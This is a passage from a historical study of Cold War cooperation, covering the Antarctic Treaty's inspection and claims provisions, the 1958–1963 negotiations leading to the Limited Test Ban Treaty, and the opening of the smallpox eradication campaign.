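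Article IV freezes territorial claims. A country can sign the treaty without giving up its own claim or recognizing anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A Soviet station in the Australian sector therefore gave Moscow no right to the land and did not weaken Australia's claim. Governments no longer had to build huts or expel foreigners to maintain their claims, which removed much of the reason for incidents like the one at Hope Bay.

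Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article I already rules out weapons tests, so the explosion ban mattered mainly for explosions a government might call peaceful, such as blasting a harbor. In November 1959 Australia and Argentina proposed allowing these after notice and consultation. The Soviet delegates wanted a complete ban. Phleger records their argument in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that exceptions would undermine Article I and make inspection harder. An inspector might not be able to tell a peaceful device from a bomb.

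Article VII lets each of the twelve countries appoint its own citizens as inspectors, with "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica. Inspectors can enter stations, examine equipment, board ships that are loading or unloading, and observe from the air. Governments must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance. Under Article VIII, inspectors are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction, so the countries they inspect cannot arrest them.

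The treaty has no sanctions like those on which Baruch's plan depended. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents, and the member governments adopt new measures only by unanimous agreement, so each government has, in effect, the veto that Baruch tried to abolish.

### Why Moscow accepted inspection in Antarctica

In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to unannounced visits by foreign inspectors in Antarctica, while still refusing to let them travel freely through its own territory. The same leaders faced the same rival in both cases, so the state of relations cannot explain the difference.

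The most likely explanation is that there was little in Antarctica for inspectors to find. Inspectors in the Soviet Union might have discovered that it had far fewer long-range missiles than Khrushchev's boasts implied, or located targets for American missiles. In Antarctica they would find scientists with tractors and weather instruments. The CIA estimate found no evidence of current Soviet military interest in the continent beyond the possible uses of scientific data. The treaty also did not require either side to dismantle anything, so the order of steps, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko, did not matter.

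Inspection also gave Moscow access to the American program, the only one larger than its own, which the US Navy supplied. The navy later made a request to the State Department because it feared that foreign inspectors would read classified papers aboard its ships. Under the proposed answer, inspectors could look at a document only long enough to establish that it was a document. Washington had made effective inspection a condition of signing, even though it had more to hide in Antarctica than Moscow did.

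The Soviet negotiators seem to have found the decision easy. In April they were ready to drop any limit on the number of inspectors, and in May Menshikov told Daniels he foresaw no major difficulties with the provision. The contrast between Antarctica and Soviet territory suggests that inspection was an obstacle in its own right, as it had been in 1946. Governments that distrust each other can accept intrusive checks if the inspectors are unlikely to learn anything of military use.

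### What the governments wanted

American officials invited the Soviet Union because they could not remove it from Antarctica. At a meeting in January 1958, Daniels told the Joint Chiefs that an international regime would help Washington observe and control Soviet activities. If the Soviets were left out, he thought, they would probably redouble their efforts. One Defense Department official said the basic issue was which arrangement would leave the United States in the best position against the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). By October 1959, the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* called Soviet membership essential and said the United States should not sign without it.

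Each side mostly wanted to deny the continent to the other. In 1959 the *New York Times* warned that the Soviet Union might build launching pads in Antarctica and blackmail the Southern Hemisphere. Missiles of the time had too short a range to make this practical, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, doubted that anyone could run useful bases there. Dulles agreed that nobody would use Antarctica for war in the near future, but he was thinking twenty or twenty-five years ahead, and compared it to Alaska, which had looked worthless when the United States bought it. Each government gave up very little by accepting a ban in 1959, and the ban protected it against the chance that its rival would one day find a use for the continent.

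The relative-gains problem was mild for the same reason. The ban took no existing weapons from either side, and the two rivals happened to agree about territorial claims, since both had refused to recognize any. Engle's supporters in Congress objected that the treaty made the Soviet Union the equal of the United States in Antarctica. The CIA had reported in its estimate that Moscow would accept nothing less, so equal status was probably part of the treaty's appeal to the Soviets.

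Money mattered more to Britain. Dodds finds that Harold Macmillan's government discussed leaving Antarctica in 1958 to save the expense. The treaty let Britain stay without outdoing Argentina and Chile in stations and surveys. The CIA analysts gave unusual weight to science as a Soviet motive, pointing to a long-established research program on weather, radio communication and the upper atmosphere. Science gave both superpowers a reason to want access to the whole continent, but it also gave them a respectable justification for being there. In July 1959 an American official called science "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

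The historian Jason Kendall Moore argues that the movement against nuclear weapons also shaped the treaty. This fits the nuclear article better than the treaty as a whole. Argentina, Chile and New Zealand preferred a complete ban on nuclear explosions. The American list of essential provisions included a general requirement of peaceful use but did not mention a nuclear ban, and the Soviet delegates said they could accept a treaty with no nuclear article. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also paused their nuclear tests the year before, so a ban in Antarctica did not interrupt any testing. Public feeling probably helped the southern governments get more than they expected, but neither superpower had come to Washington mainly to stop nuclear explosions.

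### "All mankind"

The treaty's preamble says it is "in the interest of all mankind" that Antarctica should remain peaceful and not become an "object of international discord". Nobody at the conference seriously claimed that discord in Antarctica would threaten human survival. Officials instead discussed the dangers of a shooting incident between claimants and, in the longer run, missile or submarine bases. Eisenhower had warned of "political rivalries" in his invitation. War between the superpowers might have threatened humanity, but it was unlikely to begin in Antarctica.

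By Sears's definition, this was therefore neither a success nor a failure of macrosecuritization. Public arguments for the treaty appealed to humanity, while American officials argued in private about advantage over Moscow, and both lines of argument supported the same treaty. John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, dismissed the idea that altruism had motivated the negotiators. He thought they gained little from the treaty but stood to lose a good deal without it.

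The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* connected the Antarctic Treaty to the danger of nuclear war. In January 1960 it moved its "clock of doom" back for the first time, from two to seven minutes before midnight. The *Bulletin* gave the treaty as one reason, along with Khrushchev's visit and the test ban talks in Geneva. It valued the treaty as a sign that the American and Soviet governments could agree on something.

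The phrase "all mankind" also left open who would speak for mankind. India's attempts to bring Antarctica before the United Nations in 1956 and 1958 alarmed the governments already there and gave them another reason to settle matters among themselves. In United Nations debates during the 1980s, Malaysia and other countries objected that a small group of countries had decided the future of a continent. Hobson and Corry's warning about who gets to define "humanity" applies here, though the group has since admitted new members.

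### How the treaty has fared since

The first meeting under the treaty took place in Canberra in July 1961, a month before the Berlin Wall went up. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew from the treaty. In early 1964 American inspectors visited Soviet stations. Inspectors later focused on environmental damage, and in 1993 an American official told the Christian Science Monitor that when they asked about weapons, somebody would laugh and produce a flare gun. A Greenpeace specialist, however, suspected inspectors of overlooking violations at stations run by governments that might next inspect their own countries' stations.

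The treaty's members also made new rules when US-Soviet relations were bad. In May 1980, five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, they concluded a convention to conserve fish, krill and other marine life. President Jimmy Carter had by then cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay a nuclear arms treaty in response, but he did not make cooperation in Antarctica depend on Soviet conduct.

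The convention took effect on April 7, 1982, five days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Argentina and Britain were both founding members of the Antarctic Treaty, and their delegates went on attending Antarctic meetings during the war. The Christian Science Monitor reports that these meetings did not turn into polemics. Work on minerals also continued. In February, Reagan had ordered officials to prepare the American position by mid-May (*Presidential memorandum regarding Antarctica*, 1982), and talks opened in Wellington in June. The fighting stayed outside the treaty area, though the last Argentine garrison to surrender, on Southern Thule, was only about sixty kilometers north of its boundary. Most of what the two countries were fighting over also lay north of the boundary, so the treaty did not have to restrain them from anything they urgently wanted to do.

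In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, the members agreed to ban mining. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any country with a vote can call a conference to review it. According to OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), China may take an interest in Antarctic minerals after that date. For now, China's main economic interest there is fishing.

The worst current disputes are also over fishing. On October 30, 2026, members of the commission that runs the marine convention ended their annual meeting in Hobart without agreeing on new marine reserves or revised rules for krill, the tenth year of failure (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). A rule that spread the krill catch across several areas had lapsed in 2024, and in 2025 the fleet reached the overall limit early and had to stop. China and Russia have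 blocked new reserves for a decade. Walters reports in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) that China now appears to be considering its own reserve and is seeking changes to the conservation rules similar to those Russia sought earlier.

Poor relations probably make these disputes harder to settle but don't fully explain them. The commission created its largest reserve, in the Ross Sea, in October 2016, after Russia dropped its objections to the American and New Zealand proposal. Russia had annexed Crimea more than two years earlier. The unanimity rule lets any fishing country protect its catch, whatever the state of great-power relations. It also makes the existing rules hard to weaken.

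There is less disagreement about the original bargain. After Argentina's president, Javier Milei, restated his country's territorial claim, Telyashev (2026) noted in *США и Россия едины в своей позиции по Антарктиде* that Washington and Moscow both still refuse to recognize any such claims. The treaty's members have also become a little more open. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that they published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima unusually early, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

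But inspection may be getting harder. OSW describes Chinese research facilities in Antarctica as important to China's rivalry with the United States in space. A ground station that receives satellite data can serve scientists and armed forces with the same antenna. Inspectors are free to enter and look at the station, but they may learn little about its purpose if they cannot read the data, a restriction American officials proposed for their own papers.

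## The nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had been negotiating since October 1958, through the U-2 affair, the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty was signed during a thaw in US-Soviet relations, though many people remember it as the result of two enemies frightening each other into restraint. It is not obvious whether the thaw led to the treaty or resulted from it.

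### Fallout

On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. Military analysts concluded that the bomb had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces that analysis among sixty-five declassified American documents on the ban.

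Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere. The debris included strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium. Cows ate it with their grass and it turned up in children's milk, which helped make a ban popular (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built and tested American bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone, though its own studies had raised doubts. A government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

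Fallout fits the description "threat to humanity" better than most dangers do. A test in Nevada or Siberia could put strontium into the bones of children in India or Sweden, whose governments had no bombs. Adlai Stevenson called for a test ban when he ran for president in 1956, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. White House officials, though, worried mostly about damage to America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Eisenhower told the National Security Council in May 1954.

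### The moratorium of 1958–1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The timing infuriated Eisenhower, as McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three early attempts at nuclear cooperation. Eisenhower went ahead with the American series but had the Atomic Energy Commission add tests to it, in case he decided to pause testing afterward.

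That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow did too. All three countries then hurried to test while they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. It carried out two more on November 1 and 3, after the Americans had stopped, but Eisenhower let these pass.

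The two sides' likely gains were hard to compare. Eisenhower's science advisers thought a pause would preserve the American lead, while the Defense Department thought it would deprive the United States of weapons it needed. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed the pause. State Department analysts had suggested a reason in March 1958. They thought Moscow probably saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb at little sacrifice to itself, and as an excuse for refusing nuclear weapons to China.

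The moratorium began in November 1958, the month of Khrushchev's ultimatum over West Berlin. It survived that crisis and the U-2 affair. For most of its duration, no agreement required either side to refrain from testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though it continued to abstain, and the Soviet government had already said it would refrain only as long as the Western powers did. No one could be sure of detecting a small underground test, and Eisenhower approved experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. But in April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would have been too politically damaging.

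Two months later Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev renewed his threats over Berlin and refused to accept more than three inspections a year. When he got home, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to get out of the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. He never had to answer it, because on August 30, 1961, two and a half weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviets announced that they would resume testing. They exploded a bomb on September 1, and the Americans resumed underground tests two weeks later. On October 30 the Soviets set off a bomb of 50 megatons, the largest ever, and in April 1962 Kennedy resumed testing in the atmosphere. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries together carried out more than 200 tests.

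McDonnell attributes the moratorium's collapse to three changes. American officials came to fear that secret Soviet tests would erase the US lead, cheating looked easier than it had in 1958, and leaders on both sides lost interest in the long term. Berlin was a major reason for the last change. Still, two hostile governments had gone almost three years without testing, with no treaty and no inspectors. Either side could easily resume testing, and each had gathered a large stock of test results just before the moratorium began, so they gave up little at first and more as time passed.

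### Earthquakes and inspectors

A test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. It makes a flash, a pressure wave and a radio pulse, and the wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can sample it. American acoustic sensors detected the Soviet test of September 1, 1961, almost immediately. An underground test may produce only a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes.

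The scientists at Geneva thought that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and identify 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. American scientists then studied data from their own underground tests of October 1958 and decided that the limit for underground tests was closer to 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that setting off an explosion in a huge cavern could muffle it. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton, though hiding even 10 kilotons would take a cavern of about a million cubic meters. By July 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser was counting about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year that would need checking. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests looked impossible.

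Much of this alarm was mistaken. An Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and the error lasted until 1962 because the office's work was so secret. Soviet scientists had rightly disputed the figures all along.

By then the quarrel was about how many times a year foreigners could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

| Date | American and British position, inspections a year | Soviet position |
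|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring and summer 1961 | As few as 12 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| December 1962 to early 1963 | 8 to 10, later 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over several years, or slightly more than 4 a year | 2 or 3, with a hint that even these might go |
| July 15, 1963 | A comprehensive ban preferred, but not insisted on | None |

The April figure comes from a press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, and the State Department said at the time that the two sides had not discussed a specific number. Kennedy had already privately authorized his negotiators to accept five inspections a year. The governments were therefore only two or three inspections a year apart, but Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, since the sides had not agreed how an inspection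 would work. Conservative senators and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were also demanding stricter checks than Kennedy's.

Both leaderships believed that inspectors sent to investigate possible earthquakes would also learn other things about the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had liked the idea of placing "qualified observers" there. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The Soviet leadership had let foreigners inspect any of its stations in Antarctica, where they would find no evidence of such weakness.

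### From Cuba to Moscow

On December 19, 1962, seven weeks after agreeing to take his missiles out of Cuba, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him. In his reply of December 28, Kennedy (1963) welcomed the acceptance of inspection in principle, but diplomats meeting in January could not agree on a number. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one".

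Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review* and a campaigner against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963. By Cousins's later account, Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections on the understanding that the United States would agree, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. Cousins told Kennedy that this was an honest misunderstanding and urged him to make a fresh start with a speech about peace.

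Kennedy and Macmillan meanwhile wrote to Khrushchev to propose high-level talks. He replied sourly but eventually agreed. On June 10, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that their envoys would go to Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union, and reminded them that "we all breathe the same air". The speech used some of Cousins's phrases.

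Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teletype link between their capitals. During the Cuban crisis, urgent letters between them had taken hours to encode, send and translate. On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of wanting inspections for "intelligence purposes" and then proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and in the sea, which would not need inspections.

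Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman, the wartime ambassador to Moscow, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, one of his ministers. Before the talks, Harriman and Macmillan agreed to try to conclude a ban "untied to other issues", as Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963). Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, a freeze on military budgets and an agreement on troops in Germany. At the opening meeting on July 15 he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and by evening Harriman could see that he would sign a ban without the pact, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Gromyko, by now the foreign minister, kept raising the pact all week, and Harriman and Hailsham kept replying that they would have to consult their allies.

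The hardest drafting problem was the right to withdraw. The Americans wanted a clause allowing withdrawal over other countries' nuclear explosions, meaning China's, but Gromyko refused to accept one so pointed. They agreed instead that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had put its supreme interests at risk. The delegates initialed the text on July 25, ten days after talks began, and the Senate approved it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19.

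### What the verification problem explains

The treaty provides for no inspectors, control posts or inspection quota. It allows underground tests if the debris stays inside the tester's borders, and each government monitors the other with its own instruments. Leaving out inspections removed the dispute that had blocked agreement for almost five years. The outcome supports the prediction, drawn from the failure of 1946, that remote monitoring would make agreement easier. Khrushchev agreed to the treaty even though he thought in 1963 that Western scientists were part of a plot to plant spies.

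But verification cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963. The Americans and the British had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959 and September 1961, and a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater in August 1962. These bans would have been about as easy to police as the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev rejected them all and called the 1959 offer "deceptive to the world". He may have held out because the Soviet Union had no experience of underground testing until late 1961, so a ban would have left the Americans a kind of testing that his own scientists had not tried. By 1963 both countries had also finished long series of atmospheric tests and had less to lose by stopping. That would make the treaty partly a matter of convenience, though scientists on both sides still had bombs they wanted to test.

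### Four explanations for the timing

The most popular explanation for the test ban is fear after the Cuban missile crisis, and the leaders' letters give it some support. In his December reply Kennedy wrote that perhaps only those who controlled nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". Two days later Khrushchev and Brezhnev (1962), in *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, wrote that the world now expected energetic efforts to prevent new crises. These statements were public or semi-public, and they fit poorly with what the governments did next. The January talks failed, Khrushchev hardened his position in March, and American officials were still pessimistic in April. The hotline is better evidence that Cuba frightened both governments into cooperating, because it would have helped to stop a similar crisis and a ban on atmospheric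 tests would not. Fear probably kept Kennedy and Khrushchev writing to each other after failed talks that would otherwise have ended the matter.

Concern about fallout explains what the treaty banned much better than it explains when the treaty was signed. The three powers banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed underground tests, which mostly did not. Khrushchev thought a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater would satisfy world opinion. Kennedy was so sensitive to that opinion that in April 1962 he worried about photographers capturing a mushroom cloud in Nevada, but he still approved the tests. People had been protesting since 1954, and the American and Soviet governments carried out the heaviest testing in history when the protests were at their height.

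China gets the most attention in the American documents. Burr and Richelson report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that Kennedy told the National Security Council on January 22, 1963, that the "primary purpose" of the negotiations was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, later recalled that Kennedy had wondered aloud whether an anonymous airplane could destroy the Chinese plants. An accidental bombing came up at a White House meeting on the test ban on June 21, 1963. Official editors later cut the diary passage that mentions it, but Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reprints it. On July 15, Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program himself or accept American action.

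Khrushchev would do neither. He told Harriman that a China with the bomb would be "more restrained", since whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. This was probably not his real opinion. The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing its help from the Chinese program in 1959, and in September 1963 a State Department analysis, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), concluded that the Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. But a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had come to Moscow in July 1963 for bitter talks about doctrine, and Khrushchev could hardly plot with Americans against a fellow communist state.

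On July 18 Harriman suggested to Washington, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. The foreign editor of *Pravda* had told him as much, speaking of "all 130 countries", and a few days later Gromyko's wife said at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested a nuclear weapon. Harriman thought this theory was too nebulous to rely on. The Chinese did not share his doubts, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports that on August 7 their ambassador in Warsaw complained that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly".

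So the two governments shared an interest in isolating China, but only Kennedy's was willing to go further. They did not stop China from building a bomb, which it tested on October 16, 1964. The Soviet quarrel with Beijing does help explain the timing of the limited ban, which Khrushchev proposed just as his last serious attempt to repair the alliance with China was failing. The quarrel also complicates any claim about stable relations among the great powers, since the Soviet Union and the United States drew closer in 1963 partly because the Soviet Union and China were falling out.

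The remaining explanation comes from the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues in *A Constructed Peace* that the conflict that might have led to nuclear war was about Germany, and above all about whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. On this view, a fairly stable peace took shape once the powers had settled that question, and the test ban was part of the settlement. Signing the treaty would make it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, and the Soviets in turn would leave West Berlin alone. Some West German reactions fit this explanation. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, complained bitterly to McNamara, the American defense secretary, that nobody had consulted him. Time's *Cold War* reported fears in Bonn that the treaty, combined with a non-aggression pact, would give East Germany the standing of a real state.

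The record of the Moscow talks fits Trachtenberg's argument less well. Harriman refused to bargain over Germany, and Khrushchev signed without getting anything about it in writing. Washington also did not drop its plan for a NATO nuclear force with West German participation, which alarmed Moscow more than anything else in Western policy. By McDonnell's account, the two sides did not resolve that dispute until late 1966, opening the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If there was a settlement over Germany in 1963, it was tacit and unfinished. Trachtenberg's argument is strongest as an explanation of why Berlin stayed quiet afterward.

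The four explanations are compatible, and the evidence for the Soviet side of each is mostly what Khrushchev told Westerners. He had another motive, which he raised first when the Moscow talks opened. He said people wanted results because military spending was eating up their resources (Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). Without better Soviet documents, my guess at how much each factor mattered would be unreliable.

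### Did the treaty make the thaw?

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to escape an arms race without first trusting each other. One side should announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out whatever the other side does, and invite a response. The step should be real but not endanger the country taking it. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

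The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that the second half of 1963 came close to testing the idea that small conciliatory steps could ease tensions. Kennedy gave his American University speech and stopped atmospheric tests. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America. At the United Nations, Moscow dropped its objection to observers in Yemen, and Washington dropped its objection to the credentials of the Hungarian delegates. Khrushchev said he would stop building strategic bombers. The hotline and the test ban treaty followed, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. If Etzioni was right, the thaw was itself a series of small acts of cooperation, the largest being the treaty, rather than something that came before them.

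There is good evidence that the leaders hoped a test ban would improve relations. In the spring, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that a meeting that produced a ban "would open a new chapter in our relations" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Khrushchev said in East Berlin that a ban and a non-aggression pact would create "a new international atmosphere". He had rejected a limited ban out of hand until shortly before Kennedy's speech, which he later called the best by any president since Roosevelt.

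However, Khrushchev had agreed to receive the envoys before Kennedy spoke, so the speech announced one Soviet concession as well as inviting others. The 1958 moratorium is a harder test of Osgood's theory. It also began with a unilateral halt, by the Soviets, and an invitation to join. The Americans accepted within five months, but two Berlin crises followed in the next few years. A gesture seems to have worked in 1963 partly because both leaders were already looking for a way out of the confrontation. Etzioni's sequence also ended too early to show whether the steps would have grown, because Kennedy was killed in November and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office the following October.

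The historian Vojtech Mastny's 2008 article, "The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: A Missed Opportunity for Détente?", treats the treaty as an opening that the governments failed to use. The most obvious missed opportunities are the proposals Khrushchev listed in July, which included a non-aggression pact. The State Department wanted to avoid such a pact because it might mean accepting the division of Germany, and no American president could easily have forced that on Adenauer. Yet West Germany recognized the existing borders in treaties of 1970, and in 1975 the Helsinki Final Act declared Europe's frontiers inviolable. Some of what Khrushchev asked for was therefore possible once West German politics had changed, but it is doubtful that it was possible in 1963. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, call 1963 a "little détente" and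 the next five years a period of stagnation.

### Tests and missiles after 1963

Standard counts of nuclear tests give roughly these figures:

| | Atmosphere, space and under water, to August 1963 | Underground, to August 1963 | Atmosphere, space and under water, afterward | Underground, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 115 | 0 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 490 |
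| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The treaty worked as a public health measure. Strontium-90 in milk fell from the mid-1960s, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. But the treaty did very little to control arms, and the two superpowers conducted far more tests after it than before. The Joint Chiefs had made their support conditional on an "aggressive" underground program, strong weapons laboratories, better monitoring and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests. Maintaining that ability until 1993 cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

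The treaty put no limit on missiles. According to The American Prospect (1994), American intelligence had found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place in 1961, when the United States had 185. The Soviets had about a hundred by 1963 and more than 1,300 by the end of 1970, while the Americans had stopped at 1,054. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis encouraged this huge buildup as well as restraint. Soon after the crisis, Vasili Kuznetsov, who had led the Soviet delegation at the Antarctic conference, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

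### Détente, calm and the balance of power

The case weakens the claim that rivals need détente before they can cooperate. No deliberate, lasting relaxation of tensions came before the treaty. The governments had been close to war ten months earlier, and relations had been improving for only a few weeks when Khrushchev proposed the limited ban. Defenders of the claim must either count those weeks as détente, which makes the term meaningless, or argue that the treaty required too little of either side to matter.

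The test ban better supports the weaker claim, that rivals need a period without acute crisis. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly agreed on a partial ban when the Soviets shot down the U-2. The Berlin crisis helped end the moratorium in 1961, and the Cuban crisis prevented any new initiative while it lasted. By July 1963 Berlin and Cuba were both quiet. The moratorium is an exception, since it took hold in the same month that Khrushchev issued his first Berlin ultimatum.

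Sears's condition, a stable distribution of power, was missing too. The Soviets were far behind in missiles and intended to catch up. Sears could reasonably answer that the treaty did not change the balance. McNamara told Adenauer that it would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain", while the Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviets led in very large bombs. Each side could think it was keeping an advantage, and neither had to give up a weapon. Kennedy also wanted joint action against China's bomb, a more demanding form of cooperation, but did not get it.

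The governments kept the promises they did make, with some lapses, through the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan, meant to create a reservoir, threw up debris that drifted over Japan. The US government asked for an explanation, got an unconvincing one and let the matter drop. Some American underground tests later leaked as well. Neither government wanted to lose the treaty over such incidents.

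## The eradication of smallpox, 1958–1980

In May 1958, shortly before scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss policing a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy health minister, made the proposal to member governments in Minneapolis at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in October 1977, and smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated.

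The United States and the Soviet Union began cooperating on smallpox in the mid-1960s, and most of the eradication campaign took place during détente. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign, told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that both superpowers cooperated fully and that the campaign took place when the Cold War "was at its peak". Relations were tense in 1958, but the two governments were not yet cooperating on smallpox then.

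### Zhdanov's proposal and the American silence

Smallpox passed directly from person to person and covered its victims in pustules. Its most common form killed about a third of the people it infected. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), cites an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, more than twice the toll of all the century's wars, though most of the worst-hit countries kept poor records. A vaccine had existed since 1796, and by the 1950s Europe and North America were free of the disease. In 1959 it still circulated continuously in 59 countries and territories, which held 59 percent of the world's people.

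The Soviet Union had stopped the spread of smallpox at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travelers kept bringing it back from Iran and Afghanistan. Manela puts these imported cases at hundreds a year. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication*, reports only 537 cases from 1950 to 1957, or about 67 a year. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues wrote that history, and several of them had led the campaign, so they knew the records well but were also judging their own work.

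Zhdanov argued mainly that a joint campaign would save money, because countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating their people as long as the virus survived anywhere. He also offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept in tropical heat. Manela and *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington research institute CSIS, both describe this as a yearly gift. But the WHO's accounts record only one Soviet gift of that size before 1966, when Moscow promised 25 million doses a year for three years. The Soviet Union sent most of its vaccine directly to other countries, including about 100 million doses a year to India in the early 1960s.

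Zhdanov's proposal was also a bid for influence. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO in the late 1940s, complaining that it neglected Eastern Europe, and had only just returned under Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. By then the WHO was committed to a campaign against malaria. The United States largely financed that campaign, and Soviet experts had no part in it. American delegates did not support the smallpox plan in 1958 or 1959. The assembly adopted it unanimously in May 1959 but provided no special funds. Officials preparing for Khrushchev's American tour that September suggested welcoming Soviet help with the WHO's existing work, such as the malaria campaign.

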